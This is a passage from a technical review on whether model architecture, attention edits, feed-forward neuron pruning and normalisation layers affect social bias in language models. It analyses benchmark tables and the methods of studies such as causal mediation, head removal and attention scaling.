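| BBQ, long texts | 54.6 | 53.9 | 50.8 | 72.0 | 85.1 | 78.9 |
| WinoGender | 51.3 | 50.1 | 54.7 | 54.2 | 57.6 | 64.0 |
| WinoBias, type 1 | 56.1 | 55.9 | 56.4 | 59.1 | 59.2 | 60.6 |
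| WinoBias, type 2 | 91.1 | 89.5 | 75.4 | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.3 |
| ToxiGen (lower is better) | 29.8 | 29.6 | 50.0 | 39.6 | 38.8 | 64.5 |

Working out whom the pronoun refers to requires knowledge of the world in type 1 WinoBias sentences, while grammar alone is enough in type 2. The BBQ, WinoGender and WinoBias figures measure only accuracy, so they do not show whether a model did worse for one group.

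The two Gemma releases have the same architecture but different bias scores. The 7B model's scores changed by 13.1 points on BBQ's long texts, 6.5 on its short texts, 3.5 on WinoGender, 1.7 on CrowS-Pairs and 0.1 on type 1 WinoBias. Google does not list what changed between the releases, but if the pretrained weights stayed the same, post-training alone caused these differences.

RecurrentGemma offers a cleaner check, since Botev and colleagues tested the same models before and after tuning.

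| Benchmark | 2B base | 2B tuned | 9B base | 9B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 41.1 | 43.4 | 38.7 | 39.5 |
| BBQ, short texts | 62.6 | 71.1 | 95.9 | 67.1 |
| BBQ, long texts | 58.4 | 50.8 | 78.6 | 78.9 |
| WinoGender | 55.1 | 54.7 | 59.0 | 64.0 |
| WinoBias, type 2 | 90.0 | 75.4 | 90.2 | 90.3 |
| ToxiGen (lower is better) | 56.7 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 64.5 |

Two of the largest gaps between the families appear only after tuning. The tuned RecurrentGemma 2B is about 15 points behind Gemma on type 2 WinoBias, but its base version scored 90.0, about the same as the tuned Gemma models. Likewise, RecurrentGemma 9B's accuracy on BBQ's short texts was 95.9 before tuning and 67.1 after it. Someone who saw only the tuned models could blame the recurrent layers for both gaps. The BBQ comparison is also a problem because Google gave Gemma one worked example on the short texts but lists none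 for RecurrentGemma.

Tuning doesn't explain the CrowS-Pairs gap as easily. Botev and colleagues mark higher scores as better, which suggests that they count the pairs where the model prefers the less stereotyped sentence. If so, the equivalent bias scores are about 0.54 for Gemma 2B and 0.57 for RecurrentGemma 2B. For the larger models, they are about 0.49 to 0.50 for Gemma 7B and 0.61 for RecurrentGemma 9B. The gap between the larger models is therefore 10 to 12 points, well above the roughly 4 points that seed variation would explain in a model like Pythia 410M. The gap between the 2B models is about 3 points, which is below that level.

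The gap is therefore largest where the amount of training differs most. This difference in training may be the cause, although OLMo 2 1B's CrowS-Pairs score settled early and then only fluctuated. Recurrence could also have a larger effect in larger models. One pair of models at each size is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

The most consistent difference is on ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. RecurrentGemma scores about 20 points worse than Gemma at the smaller size and 25 points worse at the larger, and its base models also score above 50. Retuning Gemma changed its scores by less than 1 point. The gap could come from the recurrent design, but it could also arise because Google ran or scored the test differently for the two families. Testing both sets of released models in the same way would show whether the gap comes from the testing.

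### Three designs trained on the Pile

Researchers can also compare attention with recurrence by using the released versions of Pythia, Mamba and RWKV that were trained on the Pile. These versions share a tokeniser, which removes a common confounder. Michaelov and colleagues compared the word predictions of the same three architectures, but they trained their own small models on other text.

The ten Pythia 410M runs make this set especially useful, since they provide a measure of seed variation for one of the designs. Mamba has a released model of similar size, with about 370 million parameters. If Mamba varies across seeds as much as Pythia does, chance alone will put a single Mamba run further from the ten-run Pythia average than

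$$2.26\times s\times\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{10}}\approx 2.4\,s$$

about 5 percent of the time. That is 2.9 points on CrowS-Pairs and 2.0 on StereoSet. A larger difference would be evidence of something other than the seed, though not necessarily of recurrence, because the developers also chose different training settings.

### A statistical analysis of 39 models

In *A Predictive Factor Analysis of Social Biases and Task-Performance*, Zhou, Camacho-Collados and Bollegala (2023) tried to separate the possible causes of bias statistically instead of finding matched pairs. They collected 39 released models that had learned to fill in hidden words, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They described each model by 30 factors, such as its number of parameters, number of layers, tokeniser, training objectives and training corpora, and tested how well these factors predicted the models' bias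 scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet.

Their scoring rule shows the model the complete sentence $S$, with nothing hidden, and computes

$$s(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{|S|}\alpha_i\log P(t_i\mid S)$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of tokens and $\alpha_i$ is the average attention weight for token $t_i$ across the model's heads. A change to the attention mechanism could therefore alter the score by changing the model's predictions or how much each prediction counts.

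Zhou and colleagues predicted the scores with gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones. They measured its success with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average score, and negative for worse ones. A factor's importance is its share of the total reduction in error. As a second check, they removed one factor at a time and refitted the trees.

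| Factor | Importance, CrowS-Pairs | Importance, StereoSet | $R^2$ without it, CrowS-Pairs | $R^2$ without it, StereoSet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | | | 0.594 | 0.652 |
| Number of parameters | 0.297 | 0.134 | 0.381 | 0.567 |
| Tokeniser | 0.191 | 0.356 | 0.544 | 0.480 |
| Whole-word masking | 0.162 | 0.169 | 0.604 | 0.642 |
| Ordinary masking | 0.136 | 0.115 | 0.601 | 0.645 |
| Lower-case text only | 0.071 | 0.080 | 0.590 | 0.278 |
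| Number of layers | 0.056 | 0.047 | 0.508 | 0.596 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that model size, tokenisation and training objectives matter most. Depth, the clearest architectural factor, has low importance. Across all 39 models, the average CrowS-Pairs score was 53.4 for models with 6 layers, 53.4 for those with 12 and 54.0 for those with 24.

The $R^2$ values of 0.594 and 0.652 come from only the 19 English models trained on general text. With all 39 models, the same method reached just 0.298 and 0.231. With 30 factors and 19 models, many different combinations of factors could explain the same scores. Language and subject area have an importance of exactly zero, but the data cannot test either factor because all 19 models have the same language and subject area.

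Many of the other factors are correlated. Whole-word masking hides all the pieces of a word at once, while ordinary masking hides individual tokens. Every model in the set uses one or the other, so knowing whether a model uses one is enough to infer whether it uses the other. This is why both look important in the table even though removing either one barely changes $R^2$. When Zhou and colleagues removed all the training objectives together, $R^2$ fell to −1.01 on CrowS-Pairs and −1.30 on StereoSet. The apparent importance of whole-word masking is based on only two models, both large versions of BERT.

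The tokeniser has the same problem. Among the 19 models, the five with a byte-pair tokeniser all belong to the RoBERTa family, and they are also the only ones trained on news, web pages and stories as well as books and Wikipedia. Because no model has the byte-pair tokeniser without the extra text, or the extra text without the tokeniser, neither the trees nor any other statistical method could separate their effects on the scores using these models. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they may have too few models for firm numerical conclusions.

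### Are byte-pair models less biased?

Zhou and colleagues also write that models with byte-pair encoding are less biased. This method builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the pair of neighbouring fragments that occurs most often. WordPiece and SentencePiece are the alternatives in the study. The averages do not support the claim:

| Tokeniser, as listed in the study | Models | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
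|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair | 16 | 53.5 | 56.4 |
| WordPiece | 17 | 53.6 | 55.1 |
| SentencePiece | 6 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Byte-pair, English models only | 13 | 54.4 | 57.8 |

Models that use byte-pair tokenisers have the lowest average score on CrowS-Pairs, by only 0.1 points, and the highest on StereoSet. When Zhou and colleagues averaged only the five highest-scoring models for each tokeniser, the byte-pair group was the most biased on both benchmarks.

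Even the 0.1-point advantage comes from three multilingual models, versions of BERT and DistilBERT, which average about 49.4 on CrowS-Pairs. Without them, the byte-pair average is higher than the other two groups' averages on both benchmarks. The three models also seem to be in the wrong group, because multilingual BERT uses a WordPiece vocabulary. Their low scores on English sentences could instead reflect their training on 104 languages.

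The averages of the five highest-scoring models are also misleading about the effect of model size. Over every model, the average is 54.4 for those with fewer than 100 million parameters and 53.6 for those with more than 300 million. The top-five average rises from 54.9 to 59.1 between the same groups, but the smallest group has only six models and the largest has 12. The top five are therefore nearly all of the smallest group but fewer than half of the largest, so their average would usually be higher in the largest group even if model size had no effect.

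### BERT at four sizes on three corpora

Training the same design at several sizes on the same text avoids most of these problems. Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) did this with BERT in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*. Their models ranged from 4 layers and 11 million parameters to 12 layers and 110 million. They trained each size on English Wikipedia, on a large web crawl called CC-100, and on the two in alternation, which gave 12 models. Models trained on the same corpus saw the same tokens.

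To measure gender bias, they used sentences such as "[pronoun] is a nurse" for 28 occupations. They compared the probability of each pronoun with its probability when the occupation was also hidden:

$$\text{gender gap}=\left|\log\frac{p_{\text{she}}}{\pi_{\text{she}}}-\log\frac{p_{\text{he}}}{\pi_{\text{he}}}\right|$$

Here $p$ is a pronoun's probability with the occupation visible and $\pi$ is its probability with the occupation hidden. Suppose revealing "nurse" raises "she" from 0.3 to 0.6 and lowers "he" from 0.5 to 0.2. The gap is then $\log 2-\log 0.4$, or about 1.6. Dividing by $\pi$ removes any general preference for one pronoun, so the gap reflects only the effect of the occupation.

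The effect of model size depended on the corpus. With Wikipedia, the gender gap grew slightly as the models became larger. With CC-100 it seemed to shrink, and with both corpora together there was no consistent trend. Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the associations in their text more fully. In their word counts, "professor" and "teacher" occurred with masculine pronouns significantly more often in Wikipedia than in CC-100.

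Other measures gave different results. When the models completed sentences about some 50 identity groups, the larger ones generally produced more negative words on every corpus, and the CC-100 models were the most negative. When Ali and colleagues then trained each model to detect toxic comments, however, the larger models wrongly marked fewer harmless sentences as toxic, and their error rates varied less between groups. Sentences that mentioned "gay", "queer" or "homosexual" still had unusually high error rates at every model size.

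The opposite gender trends are weak evidence on their own. Ali and colleagues trained one model for each combination and describe the increase on Wikipedia as slight, so a different seed might reverse it. They also trained for only 8,000 steps, and larger models may have learned more in that time. The smallest model and the second differ only in width, and the second and third only in depth, but Ali and colleagues did not analyse these effects separately. If the trends are real, a researcher who compared two sizes on one corpus could reach the opposite conclusion from one who used another corpus. The same could be true of any other architectural change.

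### When "architecture" means "vendor"

Some recent audits use the word "architecture" for differences between companies' finished models. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, compared Google's Gemma 2 with Meta's Llama 3 by having each model assign a race to people in 41 professions. Gemma 2 9B labelled 28.0 percent of the people White and 26.8 percent Black, while Llama 3.1 8B labelled 64.8 percent White and 5.0 percent Black. Shan and Mueller describe the mechanisms behind such bias as "architecture-influenced", but add that training data may interact with the architecture.

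Both families are causal transformers, but they differ in training data, tokenisers and post-training as well as in details of design, so the comparison gives no reason to attribute their different results to the design details. The results also depend on the wording of the task. When the model had to write the race before the profession instead of after it, the White share fell from 49.9 to 26.0 percent for the larger Llama 3.3 70B and from 28.0 to 27.1 percent for Gemma. This change to the prompt reduced the gap between the two models from about 22 points to about 1.

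*Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (Kumar, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) compares six models that it presents as different architectural families. Each model wrote 3,900 short texts, such as lesson plans and reports, in the role of an Indian worker with a given gender, occupation and personality. The researchers turned every sentence into a vector and measured whether it was closer to stereotypically male or stereotypically female language. The most extreme sentence determined the score for the whole text.

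| Model | Label in the study | What the label describes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | Large language model | Size |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Large language model | Size |
| Gemma 3 1B | Small language model | Size |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Large reasoning model | Training |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mixture of experts | Architecture |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | State-space model | Architecture |

Only two of the labels describe architecture, and even those do not fully separate the models by design. DeepSeek-R1 is also a mixture of experts, meaning that each token passes through only a few of its many feed-forward networks.

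The other five models all used more stereotypically female language than GPT-5 nano, and the differences were largest for Gemma 3 1B and Falcon-Mamba. Kumar and colleagues suggest that smaller or architecturally distinct models may lean less towards male stereotypes. Yet these two models have very different architectures, since Gemma 3 1B is an ordinary transformer and Falcon-Mamba has no attention. They are also the two smallest models whose names include their size, and they come from different companies with different data and post-training. GPT-5 nano, the reference point for every comparison, used its default sampling settings, while the other five shared a different set.

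The same audit also found that manipulative or callous personalities moved the language of all six models towards male stereotypes. This result is easier to interpret because differences in data, size and design could each explain why two of the models disagree, but not why all six agree.

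## What changing attention inside a trained model shows

Researchers can avoid the confounding in comparisons of released models by changing the attention inside one trained model and remeasuring its bias. The data and learned weights stay the same, so only the change to attention can explain a difference. Such experiments can show that a model's bias passes through its attention heads, but they don't show whether a model trained with another type of attention would have a different bias profile.

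### Causal mediation on one sentence

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) adapted a method from research on cause and effect. A drug may act on an illness directly and also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which affects the illness too. Causal mediation analysis separates the direct effect from the indirect effect through the aspirin, called the mediator. In a language model, changing a word in the prompt corresponds to giving the drug, and the mediator is an attention head or a neuron (one of the numbers in a layer's output).

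Their example is the prompt "The nurse said that". The measure is the odds of "he" against "she" as the next word, written $y$.

1. Run the original prompt. The model gives "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, so the odds are 0.14.
2. Change "nurse" to "man" and run the prompt again. The probabilities are now 31.5 and 2.4 percent, and the odds are 13.1.
3. Go back to "nurse", but give one component the activation it had for "man". The change in the odds is the indirect effect through that component.
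4. Use "man", but hold the same component at its activation for "nurse". The change that remains is the direct effect, which bypasses the component.

Each effect is a proportional change from the original odds:

$$\text{total}=\frac{y_{\text{man}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}}-1,\qquad \text{indirect}=\frac{y_{\text{nurse},\,z(\text{man})}}{y_{\text{nurse}}}-1,\qquad \text{direct}=\frac{y_{\text{man},\,z(\text{nurse})}}{y_{\text{nurse}}}-1$$

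The first subscript is the word in the prompt, and $z(\cdot)$ is the word that supplies the component's activation. The total effect is $13.1/0.14-1$, or about 92.6. Suppose that step 3 raises the odds from 0.14 to 0.28 and step 4 gives odds of 13.0. The indirect effect is then 1 and the direct effect about 91.9, so roughly 1 percent of the total passes through this component. In a neural network, the two effects don't have to add up to the total, although Vig and colleagues found that they nearly did for attention heads.

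The total effect measures more than stereotyping, because it also depends on how strongly the word "man" predicts "he". A model that did not associate nurses with either gender would have odds of 1 for "The nurse said that". If its odds for "man" were still 13.1, its total effect would be 12.1.

To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences from WinoBias and WinoGender that mostly avoid this problem. One begins "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and can end with "was caring", which suggests that "she" is the nurse, or "was screaming", which suggests that "she" is the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and measured the change in the odds of the two endings. Nothing in the sentence reveals either person's gender, so a model without gender stereotypes should show little change. They treated a head's attention weights from the pronoun to the rest of the sentence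 as the mediator.

### How few heads carry the effect

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. On WinoBias, swapping the attention weights of 10 heads had as large an effect as swapping all 144. The first six heads the researchers' search selected were in layers 4 and 5. One of the most influential heads attended to the stereotyped person, and another attended to the other person. In an untrained GPT-2, the effect was not concentrated in a few heads.

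The figure of 10 somewhat overstates how concentrated the effect is. Many heads reduce the effect, so a subset that excludes them can match the total even if heads outside the subset also contribute. Still, in every GPT-2 model except a small distilled version, more of the effect passed through the attention heads than around them.

On the occupation prompts, such as the one about the nurse, changing about 4 percent of GPT-2 small's neurons had as much effect as changing all of them. More than half of these neurons were in the word embeddings or the first layer, well before the influential attention heads. So even within one model, the place where gender bias appears depends on which component and task are tested.

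The GPT-2 models come in different sizes but share a training corpus, so we can compare them with the training data held constant. The table gives average total effects. The published headline figures for WinoBias and WinoGender are higher (1.05 for the largest model on WinoBias) because they exclude sentences with negative effects, then the quarter of the remaining sentences with the smallest effects.

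| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | WinoBias, all sentences | WinoGender, all sentences | Occupation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 112 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 16 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 116 |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 20 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 97 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 25 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 225 |

The effect mostly grows with model size, although not at every step. Vig and colleagues suggest that larger models reproduce the biases of their corpus more accurately. Part of the growth on WinoBias could come from better language ability instead. Depth, width and the number of heads increase together, and there is only one trained model of each size, so the table can't show which design choice matters.

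Two other next-word models, Transformer-XL and XLNet, also concentrated the effect in a few heads. BERT did so under one scoring method but not another. These models had different training data, but their similar results do not suggest that the attention variants in Transformer-XL and XLNet changed how gender bias passes through the network.

### Removing the most biased heads

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Bias A-head?*, looked for biased heads with a different measure, the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). It uses the vectors that a model gives to words. For a word $w$, such as "doctor" or "emotional", the association $s(w)$ is its average cosine similarity to feminine words minus its average similarity to masculine ones. If $X$ is a set of words stereotyped as female and $Y$ a set stereotyped as male,

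$$\mathrm{SEAT}=\frac{\left|\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)\right|}{\operatorname{sd}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w)}$$

A score of 0 means that the two sets have the same average association. Yang and colleagues multiplied the output of each head $j$ in layer $i$ by a number $m_{ij}$, which is 1 in the ordinary model and 0 if the head is removed. The derivative $\partial\,\mathrm{SEAT}/\partial m_{ij}$ estimates how much the head contributes to the score. In BERT, 45 of the 144 heads had positive values, and the researchers removed some or all of them:

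| Heads removed from BERT | SEAT | Pseudo-perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 4.09 |
| The 3 with the highest values | 1.21 | 4.16 |
| 3 chosen at random | 1.36 | 4.13 |
| The 3 with the lowest values | 1.39 | 4.20 |
| All 45 with positive values | 1.21 | 5.75 |

Removing three heads lowered the score by about 10 percent and barely affected how well BERT predicted hidden words. Removing the other 42 didn't lower the score further and harmed those predictions far more. The derivative measures the effect of a small change to one head while the rest stay the same, so it can mislead when dozens are removed at once.

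The heads also didn't affect every stereotype equally. On a second measure, based on BERT's word probabilities, removing the top 10 heads reduced the association of women with the arts over mathematics from 1.23 to 0.86. Their association with family over careers stayed at 1.39, and removing all 45 heads raised it to 1.57. Editing attention can therefore reduce one bias without reducing another, a difference that a single score would hide.

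Yang and colleagues found biased heads spread across all layers of both BERT and GPT-2 small. Vig and colleagues, who also studied GPT-2 small, found the effect mainly in the middle layers. The two sets of heads need not be the same, because Yang's group measured associations between word vectors, while Vig's group measured pronoun choices.

### Making attention broader or narrower

Another kind of edit changes every head at once. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Attend More or Less?*, multiplied all the attention scores in a trained model by a number $\beta$ before the softmax:

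$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\beta\,QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

This changes the entropy of the attention weights, $-\sum_j a_j\log a_j$, where $a_j$ is the weight on token $j$. Entropy is high when a head spreads its weight evenly and low when one token dominates. Suppose a head gives the three words of the invented message "women hate Mondays" scores of 2, 1 and 0:

| $\beta$ | "women" | "hate" | "Mondays" | Entropy (nats) |
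|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 1.02 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.09 |

Whether broader attention reduces bias depends on which words already have the highest scores. If the model wrongly treats "women" as a sign of abuse, a $\beta$ of 0.5 should help, because it cuts the weight on that word from 0.67 to 0.51. But if the scores for "women" and "hate" were swapped, a $\beta$ of 0.5 would raise the weight on "women" from 0.24 to 0.31, and a $\beta$ of 4 would cut it to 0.02.

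Zayed and colleagues tested this on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers that detect sexist tweets or toxic comments. They measured fairness by swapping the gender words in template sentences:

$$\mathrm{DP}=1-\left|P(\text{flagged}\mid\text{original})-P(\text{flagged}\mid\text{swapped})\right|$$

DP stands for demographic parity, and 1 is the fairest score. For each classifier, the researchers tried values of $\beta$ from 0 to 10 and kept the one that gave the highest DP while reducing performance on validation data by less than 3 percent. They compared the results with EAR, an earlier method that encourages high attention entropy during fine-tuning. The table shows percentage changes in DP, with standard deviations over five seeds.

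| Dataset | Model | Chosen $\beta$ | Scaling after training | EAR during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | BERT | 0.5 | +1.87 ± 0.86 | −3.30 ± 2.68 |
| Twitter | RoBERTa | 4 | +0.94 ± 0.68 | −0.19 ± 1.03 |
| Wikipedia comments | BERT | 0.3 | +2.72 ± 0.73 | −1.46 ± 1.04 |
| Wikipedia comments | RoBERTa | 9 | +2.32 ± 0.77 | +0.27 ± 0.37 |
| Jigsaw comments | BERT | 0.4 | +2.28 ± 0.17 | −0.08 ± 0.49 |
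| Jigsaw comments | RoBERTa | 0.5 | +0.60 ± 0.64 | −0.41 ± 0.93 |

The gains are small but mostly larger than the spread across seeds, and the method needs no retraining. However, adding sentences with swapped gender words to the training data improved RoBERTa more than scaling did on Twitter (1.96 percent) and Jigsaw (1.24 percent). In a separate test on GPT-Neo, a text generator, scaling made the output less toxic without harming the model's language ability.

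On two of the three datasets, reducing bias required broader attention in BERT but narrower attention in RoBERTa. Differences in pretraining are a more likely explanation than architecture, because the two models have essentially the same network design. Zayed and colleagues nevertheless describe the relationship between attention entropy and bias as dependent on architecture.

In the BERT rows, broadening attention after training improved fairness on all three datasets, whereas encouraging broad attention during training reduced fairness on two and made almost no difference on the third. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods probably changed the entropy by different amounts. Even so, the effect of the edit did not reliably predict the effect of a similar pressure during training, which is a reason for caution about edits in general.

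### ATLAS

Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Attention Speaks Volumes*, made a more targeted edit, called ATLAS, for questions with two possible answers and no evidence for either. In one example, a grandson and a grandfather are trying to book a cab, and the question is who was not comfortable using the phone. The bias ratio $b$ is the probability of the model's preferred answer divided by the probability of the other, so 1 means no preference.

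ATLAS first measures how much attention each layer gives to the preferred answer at the last token of the prompt. It selects the layer with the most, tries multiplying that attention by up to 11 factors between 0.01 and 1, and keeps the factor that brings $b$ closest to 1. It then does the same for two more layers, testing at most 33 settings per prompt instead of all 1,331 combinations. The selected layers were typically in the last third of the network.

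The researchers averaged $\exp(1-b)$ over the prompts, which gives 1 for a model with no preferences. A prompt with a ratio $b$ of 2 contributes 0.37, and one with a ratio of 3 contributes 0.14. They tested 11 BBQ categories, CrowS-Pairs and WinoGender, after adapting the prompts to this format.

| Model | Average gain, all tests | CrowS-Pairs before | CrowS-Pairs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 0.313 | 0.340 | 0.572 |
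| GPT-2 XL 1.5B | 0.190 | 0.228 | 0.391 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.440 | 0.623 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.127 | 0.439 | 0.510 |

The mean of the four gains is 0.20, lower than the 0.28 in the paper's abstract. The edit raised perplexity by less than 1 percent on average, so the text stayed fluent. The main drawback is that ATLAS must repeat its search for every prompt.

Some improvement in the score is guaranteed, because ATLAS chooses its factors to minimise the same ratio that the score is based on. The ratio is also the same whichever answer the model favours, so a model that always picked the grandson would score as badly as one that always picked the grandfather. Stronger evidence comes from a comparison on GPT-J, where scaling the selected layers reduced the ratio more than scaling random, middle-ranked or bottom-ranked layers.

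That comparison shows that the selected layers influence the answer, but they may do so for any question about two people, biased or not. Applying the same scaling to BBQ's longer texts, which do supply the answer, would help to test this. If the model then got more of those questions wrong, ATLAS would be weakening its general ability to choose an answer from the text.

### Bias in feed-forward layers

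Edits outside attention also change bias. In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) studied feed-forward layers in two Llama 3.2 models and Salamandra 2B, a model with strong Spanish training. They ran pairs of prompts that differed in one demographic word, such as "Christian" or "Muslim", and recorded how much each feed-forward neuron's activation changed. In all 30 combinations of model, language and category, the average change was largest in the final layer. However, the measure uses raw activations, so a layer whose activations are larger for every input would also score higher.

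Setting the most responsive neurons to zero changed the models' bias, but not in a consistent direction. On BBQ's short texts about religion, the one-billion-parameter Llama had a bias score of 5.33 percent, where 0 is neutral. The score fell to 3.67 when the researchers zeroed five neurons and rose to 6.67 when they zeroed 40. In the three-billion-parameter model, zeroing 20 neurons lowered the score from 6.00 to 1.50. Martra and colleagues explain that their measure identifies neurons that respond to a group but doesn't distinguish those that increase bias from those that reduce it. The smaller Llama kept 99.5 percent of its general ability on average.

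Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, used a method that does take direction into account. It estimates how much each feed-forward neuron raises the probability of a stereotyped answer over its alternative. Silencing the highest-scoring neurons reduced bias on BBQ in all three models they tested:

| Model | Bias score before | Bias score after | Loss of general accuracy (points) |
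|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.07 | 10.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 4.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.29 | 1.5 |

The large reduction in Llama's bias score may partly reflect damage to the model, since a model that answered at random would also score near zero. The smaller reduction in Olmo is more convincing because Olmo's accuracy hardly changed. In Llama, most of the neurons were in the last two of 32 layers, but those linked to disability were concentrated in much earlier layers.

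Neither study edited attention, so they don't show which component matters more. They do show that a model's bias can depend on parts of the network that a change of attention type would leave in place. The estimated location also varies with the method:

| Study | What the researchers examined | Where the signal was strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | Attention heads, on pronoun sentences | Middle layers |
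| Yang and colleagues | Attention heads, on word associations | Spread across all layers |
| Adiga and colleagues | Attention to the preferred answer | Last third of the layers |
| Martra and colleagues | Feed-forward neurons that respond to group words | Final layer |
| Gamboa and colleagues | Feed-forward neurons that favour stereotyped answers | Mostly the last layers |

*It's How You Ask* (2026) studied gender-associated language in prompts by replacing the activations of whole layers. It found the largest effects in the first eight of 28 layers, but the differences were modest and later layers also had substantial effects.

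The disagreement may arise partly because models store the same information in several places. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* used a classifier to detect stereotyped sentences from the attention outputs of GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B. Removing about 5 percent of these outputs left the classifier no better than chance. Yet setting the most informative ones to zero inside the models barely changed their StereoSet scores, from 55.97 to 55.85 for GPT-2 and from 58.22 to 57.68 for Llama. A classifier using only GPT-2's word embeddings recognised the stereotyped sentence 73 percent of the time, and residual connections can carry that information past any edited head.

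### Why an edited model differs from a retrained one

An edit changes one component and leaves every other weight unchanged, whereas training adjusts all the weights together. If a new type of attention blocked one route for a stereotype, a model trained with it could still learn the same association through its feed-forward layers or other attention heads, because the association would still be in the data.

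Temperature scaling is one example. Halving $\beta$ in a trained model broadens its attention and may change its bias. But a model trained from the start with $\beta=0.5$ could learn query weights twice as large, which would offset the smaller $\beta$ in the product $\beta QK^{\top}$. It could therefore compute exactly the same function as an ordinary model, regardless of how halving $\beta$ affected the already trained one.

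*Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied causal mediation to gender bias in models that process images and text. It points out that mediation identifies where replacing an activation changes the output most, which is not necessarily what an engineer should modify. The same caution applies to experiments that tune only a trained model's normalisation parameters.

To connect edits with architecture, researchers would need a change that can't simply be undone by adjusting the weights, such as limiting full attention to a sliding window or replacing softmax with sparsemax. For the sliding window, they could train several models with full attention and several with the window on the same data, then compare the two groups' average bias profiles. They could then impose the same window on the trained full-attention models and measure how their profiles changed. If adding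 the window after training and training with it from the start shifted the same categories by similar amounts, beyond the variation between seeds, then edits to trained models could help predict the effects of architecture.

A final step would be to continue training the edited models on the original data. If the window had lowered a model's bias score for religion and the score returned to its old level during this training, the other weights would have compensated for the lost attention. Repeating the mediation analysis could then show whether the bias had moved to other heads or into the feed-forward layers.

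## What is known about normalisation layers

BatchNorm, which is common in image models, could change how a network treats a small demographic group, because it normalises examples from different groups together. Most language models instead use LayerNorm or RMSNorm, which normalise each token separately. Choosing LayerNorm or RMSNorm probably has little effect on bias, but no published study appears to have tested this by retraining a language model.

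### How BatchNorm links groups

Suppose 90 percent of the people in a dataset belong to one group and 10 percent to another. A feature has a mean of 0 in the larger group and 3 in the smaller group, with a variance of 1 in each. BatchNorm uses the mean and variance of everyone together:

$$\mu=0.9\times 0+0.1\times 3=0.3,\qquad \sigma^2=1+0.9\times 0.1\times 3^2=1.81$$

The standard deviation is about 1.35, so BatchNorm moves the group means to −0.22 and 2.01. Normalising each group separately would move both to 0.

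Problems could arise in the next step, which in many networks sets negative values to zero. Suppose the smaller group's mean were −3 instead of 3, each group's values were normally distributed, and BatchNorm's learned scale and shift were still 1 and 0. The next step would then set the feature to zero for 99.7 percent of the smaller group but only 38 percent of the larger one. Training can adjust the scale and shift to prevent this, but both groups share them, and most of the training examples come from the larger group.

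The mix of people in a batch also varies by chance. A batch of 32 contains about three members of the smaller group on average, but it may easily contain one or six. With the original means of 0 and 3, the approximate results are:

| Smaller group's members in the batch | Larger group's mean after BatchNorm | Smaller group's mean after BatchNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.08 | 2.58 |
| 3 | −0.21 | 2.05 |
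| 6 | −0.37 | 1.58 |

The smaller group's mean moves by 1.0 between the first and last rows, and the larger group's by less than 0.3. The network therefore receives a noisier signal about the smaller group during training. This does not necessarily make the network less accurate for that group, since noise can also discourage overfitting.

### BatchNorm and memorisation

The closest experimental evidence concerns unusual examples, not demographic groups. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (Doan, Gu and Alouani, 2026) compares image classifiers trained with and without BatchNorm on datasets containing some deliberately mislabelled images. Because nothing in an image predicts its wrong label, a model can reproduce that label only by memorising it. The models with BatchNorm memorised more wrong labels on all four datasets. They also made it easier for an attacker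 to work out which images were in the training data.

Doan and colleagues explain this by studying a batch with one outlier that the model has not yet learned. A training step raises the model's confidence in the outlier's label, and BatchNorm multiplies this increase by

$$\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right)^2\kappa^2$$

Here $\gamma$ is BatchNorm's learned scale, $\sigma$ is the batch's standard deviation, and $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1 that approaches 1 in large batches. The outlier pushes $\gamma$ up, while the typical examples largely determine $\sigma$, so the ratio grows during training and the model memorises the outlier faster. Penalising a high ratio cut memorisation from 100 percent to almost zero in most cases. This was below the level of models without BatchNorm, so the penalty did more than cancel BatchNorm's effect.

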